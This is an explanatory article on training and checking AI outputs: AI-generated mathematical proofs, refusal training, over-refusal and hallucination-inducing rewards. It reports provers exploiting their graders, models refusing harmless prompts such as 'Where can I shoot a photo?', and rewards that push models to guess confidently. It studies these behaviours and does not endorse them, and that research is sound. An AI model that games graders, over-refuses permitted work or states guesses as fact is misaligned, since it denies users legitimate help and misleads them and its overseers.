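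Shao and colleagues' main defence is to keep improving the grader with the prover's latest proofs, so that a trick that works in one round may fail in the next. This depends on a person or a program detecting the trick. In the final system, a single model writes the proofs, grades them and checks the grades. If it gets a theorem wrong, it may use the mistaken version in a proof and then accept that step in all 64 readings. The experts who marked the competition proofs were outside this loop, as Lean would be.

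### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

Expert marking of research mathematics is slow, even for a few proofs. OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems in February 2026 and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In August, the company avoided some of this difficulty by publishing ten new results with a Lean version of every argument (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*).

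On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time, most of the main results came without a formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of them have a Lean version, or roughly 156 results if each family has one main result. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company plans to add more Lean versions.

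OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one of them and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. More than half of the results have no Lean version, and he is mainly worried about those.

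Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it mostly reflects how much experts could read in a day, so it can't be used to estimate how many proofs are wrong. A Lean proof also doesn't settle whether the argument in a manuscript is correct. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but Lean has checked a different argument from the one in the paper.

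Some of the prose is also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the manuscripts AI slop, and another mathematician couldn't understand the one about a favourite problem of his. When Lean checks the proofs, an unreadable proof earns the same reward as a clear one. A grader of prose proofs can reward clarity as well as correctness, but this gives the prover another judgement to exploit.

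## Refusals of harmful requests as correct answers

The refusal "I can't help with that" is correct for some prompts and wrong for others, whereas the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who asked for it.

| Prompt | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | "Find its process ID and pass that number to the kill command." | "I can't help with that." |
| "How do I kill my business partner?" | "I can't help with that." | Any practical advice |

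Both prompts contain the word "kill". The wording of the refusal doesn't show which of them it suits, and there is no fact to check it against. A verifier has to judge the request, using a policy that sets out what the model should and shouldn't help with. (Abstentions, in which a model declines because it doesn't know, do depend on facts.)

### What the policy decides

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI sorts safety-related prompts into categories, such as privacy and illicit wrongdoing, and writes a specification for each category that defines unsafe output. The older rule on wrongdoing required the model to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for it, or came close. The newer rule prohibits answers that would make harmful action materially easier. If someone asks which methods car thieves find most effective,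 a broad overview of well-known methods is now correct, whereas the older rule probably required a refusal.

The user's intention also matters. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the newer policy requires a refusal even for general information that it would otherwise allow. The verifier can only infer intentions from the prompt, and small changes in wording can mislead it. Yuan and colleagues give two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. One looks like an engineering exercise, and the other opens by asking how to light the charge. OpenAI's o3, which had been through refusal training, answered the first in full and refused the second, although any danger from the details would be the same in both cases.

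People also disagree about the labels. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, acknowledge that others may disagree with their choices about which requests are safe. Yuan and colleagues say that their classifier sometimes labels prompts as malicious that arguably also have legitimate uses.

### How many refusals to add to the SFT data

SFT needs no special loss for refusals. Developers pair harmful prompts with refusals, mix these pairs with ordinary ones and train on everything together.

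Bianchi and colleagues tested how many refusals this takes. They fine-tuned two LLaMA models and one Falcon model on 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, the instruction dataset that Huerta-Enochian and Ko also used, mixed with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The harmful prompts came from a collection of people's attempts to get bad answers out of a model. GPT-3.5 rewrote the questions as instructions and supplied safe answers, most of them refusals. In one, it declines to explain how to break into a house and offers to help with something legal.

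Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the team checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples reduced the harmfulness scores, and adding 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the combined data) reduced them substantially. The abstract gives the share as 3%, while *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives it as about 5% when citing the same study. The additions barely affected general ability. With 2,000 safety examples, accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, was 77.09%, compared with 77.16% without them.

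The figure of a few per cent may not hold in other settings, though. The team always used 20,000 ordinary examples, so the experiment can't show whether the share of refusals matters or only their number. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the harmful requests were direct, not designed to get around refusals.

The form of the training prompts also affected how often models refused. Models trained to refuse questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The content was the same, so the models had partly learned to refuse based on whether a request was phrased as a question or an instruction.

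*Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeats the recipe on newer models, with 1,000 refusals and 20,000 Alpaca examples. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused over 75%. But the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

### Why a stock refusal is easy to learn

A few hundred worked solutions wouldn't teach a model much mathematics, but the same number of refusals is more effective because refusals resemble one another and nearly all the information in a stock refusal is in its first words.

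Suppose a base model begins its answer to a harmful prompt with "Sorry" 1% of the time, and then gives each of the other 30 tokens in a stock refusal a probability of 0.97. The first token adds 4.61 to the summed loss and the other 30 together add 0.91, so the first token accounts for 83% of the total. Once training has made "Sorry" likely, the model can already write the rest. Each refusal in the data also raises the probability of the same opening, whereas different worked solutions need different tokens.

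In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed how well base models can already complete a refusal. They took 330 harmful instructions, supplied the opening words of a refusal to each, and let the base model continue. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
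| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary writing, people who start with "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they were asked, and the base models had apparently learned this in pre-training. The safety-trained versions relied heavily on such openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

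Qi and colleagues also measured where in an answer the safety training had changed the models' predictions. They gave the chat and base versions the same harmful answers and calculated the KL divergence of the chat model's predictions from the base model's at each position. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, where the two models' predictions were close. Refusals learned this way are fragile because the training has little effect on the model after the first few tokens.

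The training did little to change the models' later tokens. People who write example refusals don't usually begin with half of a harmful answer. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal never samples a harmful beginning, so it is never penalized for continuing one. Qi and colleagues extended the effect to later tokens by training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals.

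These measurements come from models released in 2023 and 2024. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a related kind of training for models that reason before they answer. They start the reasoning with a flawed passage that could lead to a harmful answer, exclude that passage from the loss, and have the model correct it.

### Over-refusal as a failure of generalisation

When Bianchi and colleagues trained a model on data that included 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the total, it gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, which included questions such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" If "shoot" and "kill" appear only in the harmful training prompts, refusing every prompt with those words fits the data as well as refusing every harmful prompt. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their data contained too few harmless prompts with such words.

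Training a model to refuse harmful prompts can also make it more likely to refuse other prompts. The size of this effect depends on K, the term in the earlier formula for how strongly training on one prompt affects another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* estimates K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful and 25 ordinary ones. K was high between the harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes throughout training and changed little. Each step that made the model more likely to refuse a harmful prompt therefore also made it more likely to refuse the look-alikes. Even for an ordinary prompt about how hurricanes form, the probability of a refusal rose to about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. The paper proposes an extra stage before refusal training to separate the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and look-alikes.

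Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the cues that models associate with refusal. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove only the harm, and they call the harmless remainder a refusal trigger. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally.

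Before safety training, a Llama-3 model modified to stop refusing declined about 4% of these harmless rewrites. After SFT on refusals alone, it declined all of them. When harmless examples had 80% of the weight in the loss, it still declined 71%. It declined only 45% of versions that GPT-4o had reworded to be much less like the original prompts, so similarity to the harmful data mattered.

The team then tested the rewrites as training data. One mixture combined the refusals with about 22,000 generic examples from Alpaca, and the other combined them with 248 harmless examples matched to the harmful prompts.

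| Test of the modified Llama-3 | Before | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat prompts refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Difficult harmless look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples caused far fewer false refusals, even though there were only about a ninetieth as many. This comparison changes both the number and the kind of examples, but another test suggests that the kind made the difference. Refusals of ordinary chat prompts rose from 21% to 55% when the team used less closely matched rewrites, and to 60% with the least similar rewrites, about the same as with Alpaca.

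The size of the benefit is harder to judge. A 96% refusal rate on school mathematics problems is strange for a model trained on 22,000 ordinary answers. Bianchi and colleagues added 2,000 refusals to 20,000 Alpaca examples, and their model still answered ordinary instructions. Xue and colleagues presumably gave refusals much more influence, so matched examples may help less in a typical mixture. The model trained with matched examples also complied with more harmful requests, and it still refused over half of the difficult look-alikes.

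The problem also occurred with RL. When Xue and colleagues trained the model with a rule-based reward, it refused no mathematics problems with either set of harmless examples. But it refused 98% of the difficult look-alikes when trained with the generic examples, compared with 57% when trained with the matched examples.

These percentages come from searching the answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The search takes little compute, but it can count an apology in a helpful answer as a refusal, or miss a refusal worded unusually.

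### Why rewarding only refusals fails

Suppose a model is trained only on harmful prompts and receives a reward of 1 for each refusal. Refusing everything then earns the maximum reward, and a model that answers the prompts it classifies as harmless loses reward whenever it misclassifies a harmful one. The next table compares this setup with one in which half the prompts are harmless and answering them also earns a reward of 1.

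| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Average reward, harmful prompts only | Average reward, half harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Distinguishes them, with mistakes | 95% | 90% | 0.95 | 0.925 |

Adding a few harmless prompts may not stop a model from learning to refuse everything. If only 5% of the prompts are harmless, a model that refuses everything gets an average reward of 0.95, slightly more than the 0.9475 for the model that distinguishes between prompts. The harmless prompts also have to look harmful. Otherwise a model can get nearly the full reward by refusing every prompt that mentions killing, including harmless ones.

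Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report a clear example. They trained models that write out their reasoning, using four rewards for harmful prompts:

- The reasoning has to assess explicitly whether the request is safe.
- The reasoning and the final answer must both be free of harmful content.
- The final answer has to agree with the safety assessment.
- The final answer should include useful advice along with any refusal.

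GPT-4o scored the model's answers against guidelines that another model had written for each prompt. The training also included problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. In a second version, the team added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model earned reward on these by recognising that the request was safe and answering it well.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Average rate of false refusals | Average safety score |
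|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.67% | 51.68% |
| Without harmless look-alikes | 47.67% | 98.99% |
| With harmless look-alikes | 22.33% | 96.05% |

The mathematics and programming problems didn't prevent over-refusal, just as the generic Alpaca examples hadn't in Xue and colleagues' experiment. Adding look-alikes more than halved the false refusals and lowered safety by about three points, but false refusals were still nearly five times as common as before training. The reward for useful advice didn't solve the problem either, since a model can give good advice while refusing a request it should have answered.

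### Training on reasons for refusing

A stock refusal gives no explanation of what was wrong with the request. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and used for its o1 and o3 models, trains the model to work this out from the policy. Yuan and colleagues describe the SFT stage as follows:

1. The developers add the relevant policy to a prompt, and a reasoning model consults it before answering.
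2. A judge model, which also has the policy, removes examples with unsafe answers.
3. The developers train the model on the original prompt without the policy, using the recorded reasoning and final answer as the target.

The model therefore has to learn the policy well enough to reason about it without seeing it. RL then rewards the model for correctly refusing or complying.

This should weaken the link between surface cues and refusal. The refusal comes after reasoning that differs from prompt to prompt, so the first few tokens no longer determine the decision. If the data also include the Python question, its target can include the reason for answering, which is that stopping a program harms nobody.

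But the policy itself can cause over-refusal. When Wu and colleagues gave a model only safety rules, it became too cautious, so they added general rules about being helpful. They tested their method on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, using prompts that disguise harmful requests.

| Method | Average share of safe answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 21.9% |
| Rules included in every prompt, without training | 84.4% |
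| SFT on reasoning guided by the rules | 81.1% |
| STAR-S, with practice at correcting flawed reasoning | 93.6% |

Ordinary SFT on the guided reasoning did about as well as including the rules in every prompt, so the model had largely learned the rules. Training the model to correct mistakes added another 12 points.

A reward for safe answers doesn't necessarily improve the reasoning behind them. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by GRPO with a single reward for safety. On a benchmark that grades both answers and reasoning, 98.75% of its answers were safe, but only 27.25% of its reasoning passed, compared with 24.62% before training. With the four rewards, 77.92% of the reasoning passed. As with proofs, though, rewarding the reasoning gives the model another grader to exploit. The final safety tests used a different grader from the one used in training, so the improvement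 is less likely to have come only from exploiting GPT-4o's grading.

Sun and colleagues also tried to keep safety training from making the model worse at other tasks. Write g_s for the update that improves safety and g_r for the one that improves general reasoning. If the two conflict, their dot product is negative, and the method removes the conflicting part:

corrected g_s = g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / (g_r · g_r)] g_r

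For example, if g_s is (3, −1) and g_r is (0, 1), the corrected safety update is (3, 0), without the part that would have harmed reasoning. In the ablation, leaving out this correction lowered scores from 93.1% to 90.6% on MATH-500 and from 33.7% to 32.5% on a programming test. These differences are small enough that repeated runs would be useful.

### Safe-completions

Under deliberative alignment, the model still had to choose between complying and refusing. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completions, an approach based on evaluating the output instead of sorting prompts into those to answer and those to refuse. In the SFT stage, the model learns to answer fully, give general guidance that leaves out dangerous details, or refuse with a reason and suggest alternatives.

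In the RL stage, one reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score h and another gives it a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The final reward is their product:

r = h × s

Helpfulness can mean doing what the user asked or offering something else that serves the user's aims. The next table uses invented scores for a question about a dangerous technical subject, and includes the average of h and s for comparison.

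| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| General guidance within the policy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Fuller answer with a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Averaging the scores would give dangerous instructions almost as much reward as a bare refusal, whereas multiplying them gives dangerous instructions no reward. Multiplying also discourages a model from refusing everything, because a bare refusal of a harmless question gets little reward while a good answer can get the full amount. The last row shows a weakness of this method: a minor violation can increase the reward if it makes the answer much more useful, so the result depends on how severely the safety model scores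 borderline cases.

GPT-5 answered the pyrotechnics question as intended. It declined to give specific currents and battery types, but it referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft questions for suppliers.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, sampling four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with safe-completions was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and its mistakes were less severe. They saw similar differences between o3 and GPT-5, though those models differ in many other ways.

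The controlled comparison is good evidence that the change in training caused the difference in scores. But the graders applied OpenAI's own policies, so a higher safety score means closer agreement with those policies. The helpfulness scores cover only answers that were graded safe, so if the two versions gave unsafe answers to different prompts, their helpfulness was measured on somewhat different sets of prompts.

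Other developers are also moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on training models to explain their refusals and suggest safer alternatives. Under its own method, the model still refuses, but more constructively.

### Comparing stock refusals, reasons and preferences

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training base models to refuse harmful requests: ordinary SFT, SFT with reasoning that explains why a request is safe or harmful, and ORPO. ORPO is a form of preference training that combines SFT on a chosen answer with a penalty on a rejected one.

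In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and the second is the percentage of harmless look-alikes that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| SFT | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasons | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
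| ORPO | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

Ordinary SFT did worst overall. It caused the most over-refusal in every model and still left many harmful answers. Adding reasons reduced over-refusal in all three models, especially Gemma, but barely changed how often they complied with disguised requests. On another set of harmful prompts, adding reasons helped much more, reducing harmful answers from 34.3% to 6.7% in Llama and from 31.0% to 7.9% in Gemma. ORPO gave the fewest harmful answers on the disguised requests, but it led all three models to refuse about a third of the look-alikes.

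The comparison is somewhat uneven because the methods used different training data. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needed a rejected answer for each prompt, so the team gave it 11,179 examples built from the safety dataset. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, which gave the second method extra information from a stronger model. Refusals of borderline prompts also varied by chance. When the team ran the same Gemma model twice with the same settings, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

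Nguyen and colleagues also examined how the models produce refusals internally. They looked for three properties:

- Refusal shouldn't depend on just a few components of the network.
- Making the model refuse more shouldn't damage its other abilities.
- Developers should be able to correct refusals with small, local edits.

None of the methods had all three. Training on reasons changed how refusal worked internally. After this training, the difference between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts in Llama and Qwen grew gradually from layer to layer, whereas after SFT or ORPO it peaked in the middle layers. But editing a single component didn't reliably correct refusals in any model where the team tried it.

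The second property seems to depend on the model as much as on the training method. To test the property, the team added a vector to the activations that pushes the model towards refusing. In Llama, a strong push reduced accuracy on a knowledge test to between 0% and 4% after all three kinds of training. In Gemma, accuracy stayed almost the same.

Nguyen and colleagues present their result as a trilemma, in which improving one property worsens another. Their experiments don't establish that this conflict is unavoidable. They tested three methods on models of 8 or 9 billion parameters and left out RL on the model's own answers, which both SAVeR² and safe-completions use. Some of their objections also have no direct bearing on the three properties. For example, they fault training on reasons partly because the answers take longer to generate.

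## Declining to answer when the model does not know

An abstention such as "I don't know" is correct only if the model lacks the answer, so the same prompt can need different labels for different models. If asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, a model that reliably produces the correct name (Punta Gorda) should answer, while one that names a different town on each attempt should abstain.

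Refusal labels come from a policy and are the same for every model, but developers have to test each model to find out which questions it should abstain from answering. If they reuse a small model's abstention data for a larger one, they train the larger model to say it doesn't know answers that it does know.

### Building abstention data by testing the model

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set once and compared its answers with the reference answers. They kept the correct answer in each example and added "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly, or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. They then ran ordinary SFT on these examples. In a variant, they replaced the correct answer with an expression of uncertainty wherever the model had been wrong, which trains the model to abstain outright.

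A single attempt is a noisy test of whether a model knows the answer. On a four-option question, a model with no relevant knowledge guesses right a quarter of the time, and each lucky guess is labelled "sure". In another variant, the team sampled ten answers per question, calculated their entropy, and labelled the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure". This handles lucky guesses better, but a question that gets the same wrong answer ten times has zero entropy and is also labelled "sure". Checking several samples against the reference answer avoids both problems.

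The team measured average precision, which is high when a model's high-confidence answers are right more often than its low-confidence ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary SFT in 10 of 12 comparisons across three models and two datasets. Six of the 10 gains were under one point, and the three above 10 points all came from the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

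Developers can also make the opposite error and supply an answer that the model doesn't know. SFT then makes the model more likely to state something it has no basis for. Researchers have long suspected that this teaches models to hallucinate, that is, to produce plausible but false statements.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, using questions about people, places and organisations. They asked each question with ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

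| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

The team fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size from different categories and tested it on other questions, so the new facts themselves couldn't help. They recorded accuracy when it peaked on a separate development set (after five to ten passes through the data) and again after 50 passes.

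| Training data | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy after 50 passes | Highly known test facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In mixed datasets, unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy peaked, because the model had learned few of them by then. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned them all but had begun to fail on facts it knew before. The best training data were facts the model knew imperfectly, presumably because it had little left to learn from facts it always got right.

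Gekhman and colleagues fitted a formula to accuracy over the course of training:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole dataset. For kinds of questions not in the training data, the coefficients were smaller, at 3.2 and −3.0. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places could therefore also make it worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

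The team then took a dataset of half known and half unknown facts and replaced the answers for the unknown facts with "I don't know". The next table converts their figures into shares of all test questions.

| Labels on the unknown half | Training stopped | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | At the peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | At the peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
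| Correct answers | After 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | After 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the peak, relabelling reduced wrong answers by about 35 points and right answers by about 7. It also largely prevented the damage from longer training. This fits an earlier finding, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar questions in their training data. However, all of Gekhman and colleagues' results come from one model.

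### Guessing or interference

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained each model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on known facts that were not in the training data. For the smallest model, accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed near 96% when they trained only on known facts.

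There are at least two possible explanations. The model may learn a general habit of answering without any basis, as Gekhman and colleagues suggested, or new facts may interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts with both kinds of name.

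| Names of 10,000 invented places | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, with two tokens replaced by random ones | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, with one token replaced | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 10.3 points |

With a million invented places, the fall was 39 points for name-like places and at most four for random identifiers. A general habit of guessing should have caused similar falls in both cases, so the result favours interference as the explanation. It doesn't rule out that the model learned to guess only about names that resemble those in the training data.

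Interference also suggests a remedy, which is to limit how much the model's predictions change during further training. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, kept a frozen copy, and penalised the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and the model's as training continued. Accuracy then fell by about two points instead of 15, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. When the model did not need to learn new facts, they could instead update only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model then learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the held-out facts.

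Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, where the new facts are scattered through ordinary answers. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard SFT, 1.7 with the KL penalty and 0.9 with attention-only training. These experiments measure how much a model forgets, but they don't test whether it declines to answer when asked about something it never knew.

### When answering pays

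In RL, the reward determines when abstaining is worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −c and an abstention 0. If the model is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is p − c(1 − p). This is above zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty c | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

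*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses this reward for RL and suggests a wrong-answer penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. The usual RLVR reward has no penalty (c = 0), so even a guess with a one-in-a-million chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Partial credit for abstaining works much like a penalty for wrong answers. If an abstention earns b, the threshold becomes (b + c) / (1 + c), so credit of 0.5 with no penalty gives a threshold of 50%, the same as a penalty of 1 with no credit.

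By these rules, relabelling was worthwhile in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.19, since it reduced right answers by 6.7 points and wrong answers by 34.6 points.

GRPO applies the threshold without an estimate of p. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions.

| Answer | Advantage with c = 0 | Advantage with c = 1 |
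|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.44 |
| Abstention | −0.58 | +0.16 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −1.12 |

With c = 1, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. With c = 0, the group's mean reward can't be negative, so an abstention never has a positive advantage. Also with c = 0, if a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, all its rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from it.

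In *TruthRL* (2025), a right-or-wrong reward quickly reduced abstentions to almost none, while a penalty of 1 for wrong answers preserved them. With the penalty, abstentions became rarer in groups that also contained a right answer and more common in groups that didn't.

A fixed penalty can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes models that collapse into abstaining under the same reward. Early in training, the groups that most affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Each of these groups makes abstaining more likely, presumably even on questions the model could have answered. Once groups contain only abstentions, the model stops learning.

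Collapse is avoidable, however. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Careful SFT on abstentions before RL also helped models abstain when they should. RL can reinforce abstentions only if the model samples some, so a model that always answers may need this SFT first.

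### Whether right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from rewards to the tests developers use to compare models. They begin with pre-training. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

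The exact bound subtracts terms for the number of possible answers, the amount of data and any miscalibration (a mismatch between a model's probabilities and how often it is right). For a well-calibrated model with a million training examples, the 20% figure implies an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, that minimum rises to about 18%.

Post-training could in principle teach the model to abstain on such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the common tests discourage it. They prove that if a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs. For example, suppose that on a test of 100 questions, one model answers 60 correctly and abstains on the rest. Another gives the same 60 answers but guesses on the other 40 and gets 4 of them right. The guessing model scores 64 and the abstaining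 model 60. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guessing model would score 28 and the abstaining model would still score 60.

Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, could still score an abstention below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. The team proposes adding a confidence target t to existing tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would state a penalty of t / (1 − t) for mistakes. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, but its formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a 67% target. In a later version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues call such tests "open rubric" evaluations.

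The proof is sound, and *TruthRL* supports it when the grade is also the RL reward. It is harder to show that benchmark scores cause hallucinations in finished models. A benchmark affects a model only if developers train for it or use it to choose between models, and the 2025 paper includes a survey and a proof but no training experiment that tests the effect of benchmark scores.

Other parts of post-training encourage guessing too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a reward model trained on their choices can score a plausible made-up answer above "I don't know". SFT on facts the model does not know may also encourage guessing. Changing the benchmarks would affect these causes only indirectly.

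A stated penalty also helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Suppose it is 90% confident but right 60% of the time. With c = 3 it will answer, and its expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions was close to its accuracy before RL but further from it afterwards. Adding the penalty to a test's instructions can't correct overconfidence, but training with the penalty can, because the reward then depends on how often the model is right.

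Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too simple. A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. Training could instead have the model state a probability q that its answer is right, for example with a penalty of (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is lowest when q equals the true probability p. But users may not want such numbers, and Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

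According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A model that answered only from a small database and abstained on everything else would avoid them, but few people would find such a model useful. The practical question is how many right answers a model must give up to avoid a given number of wrong ones.

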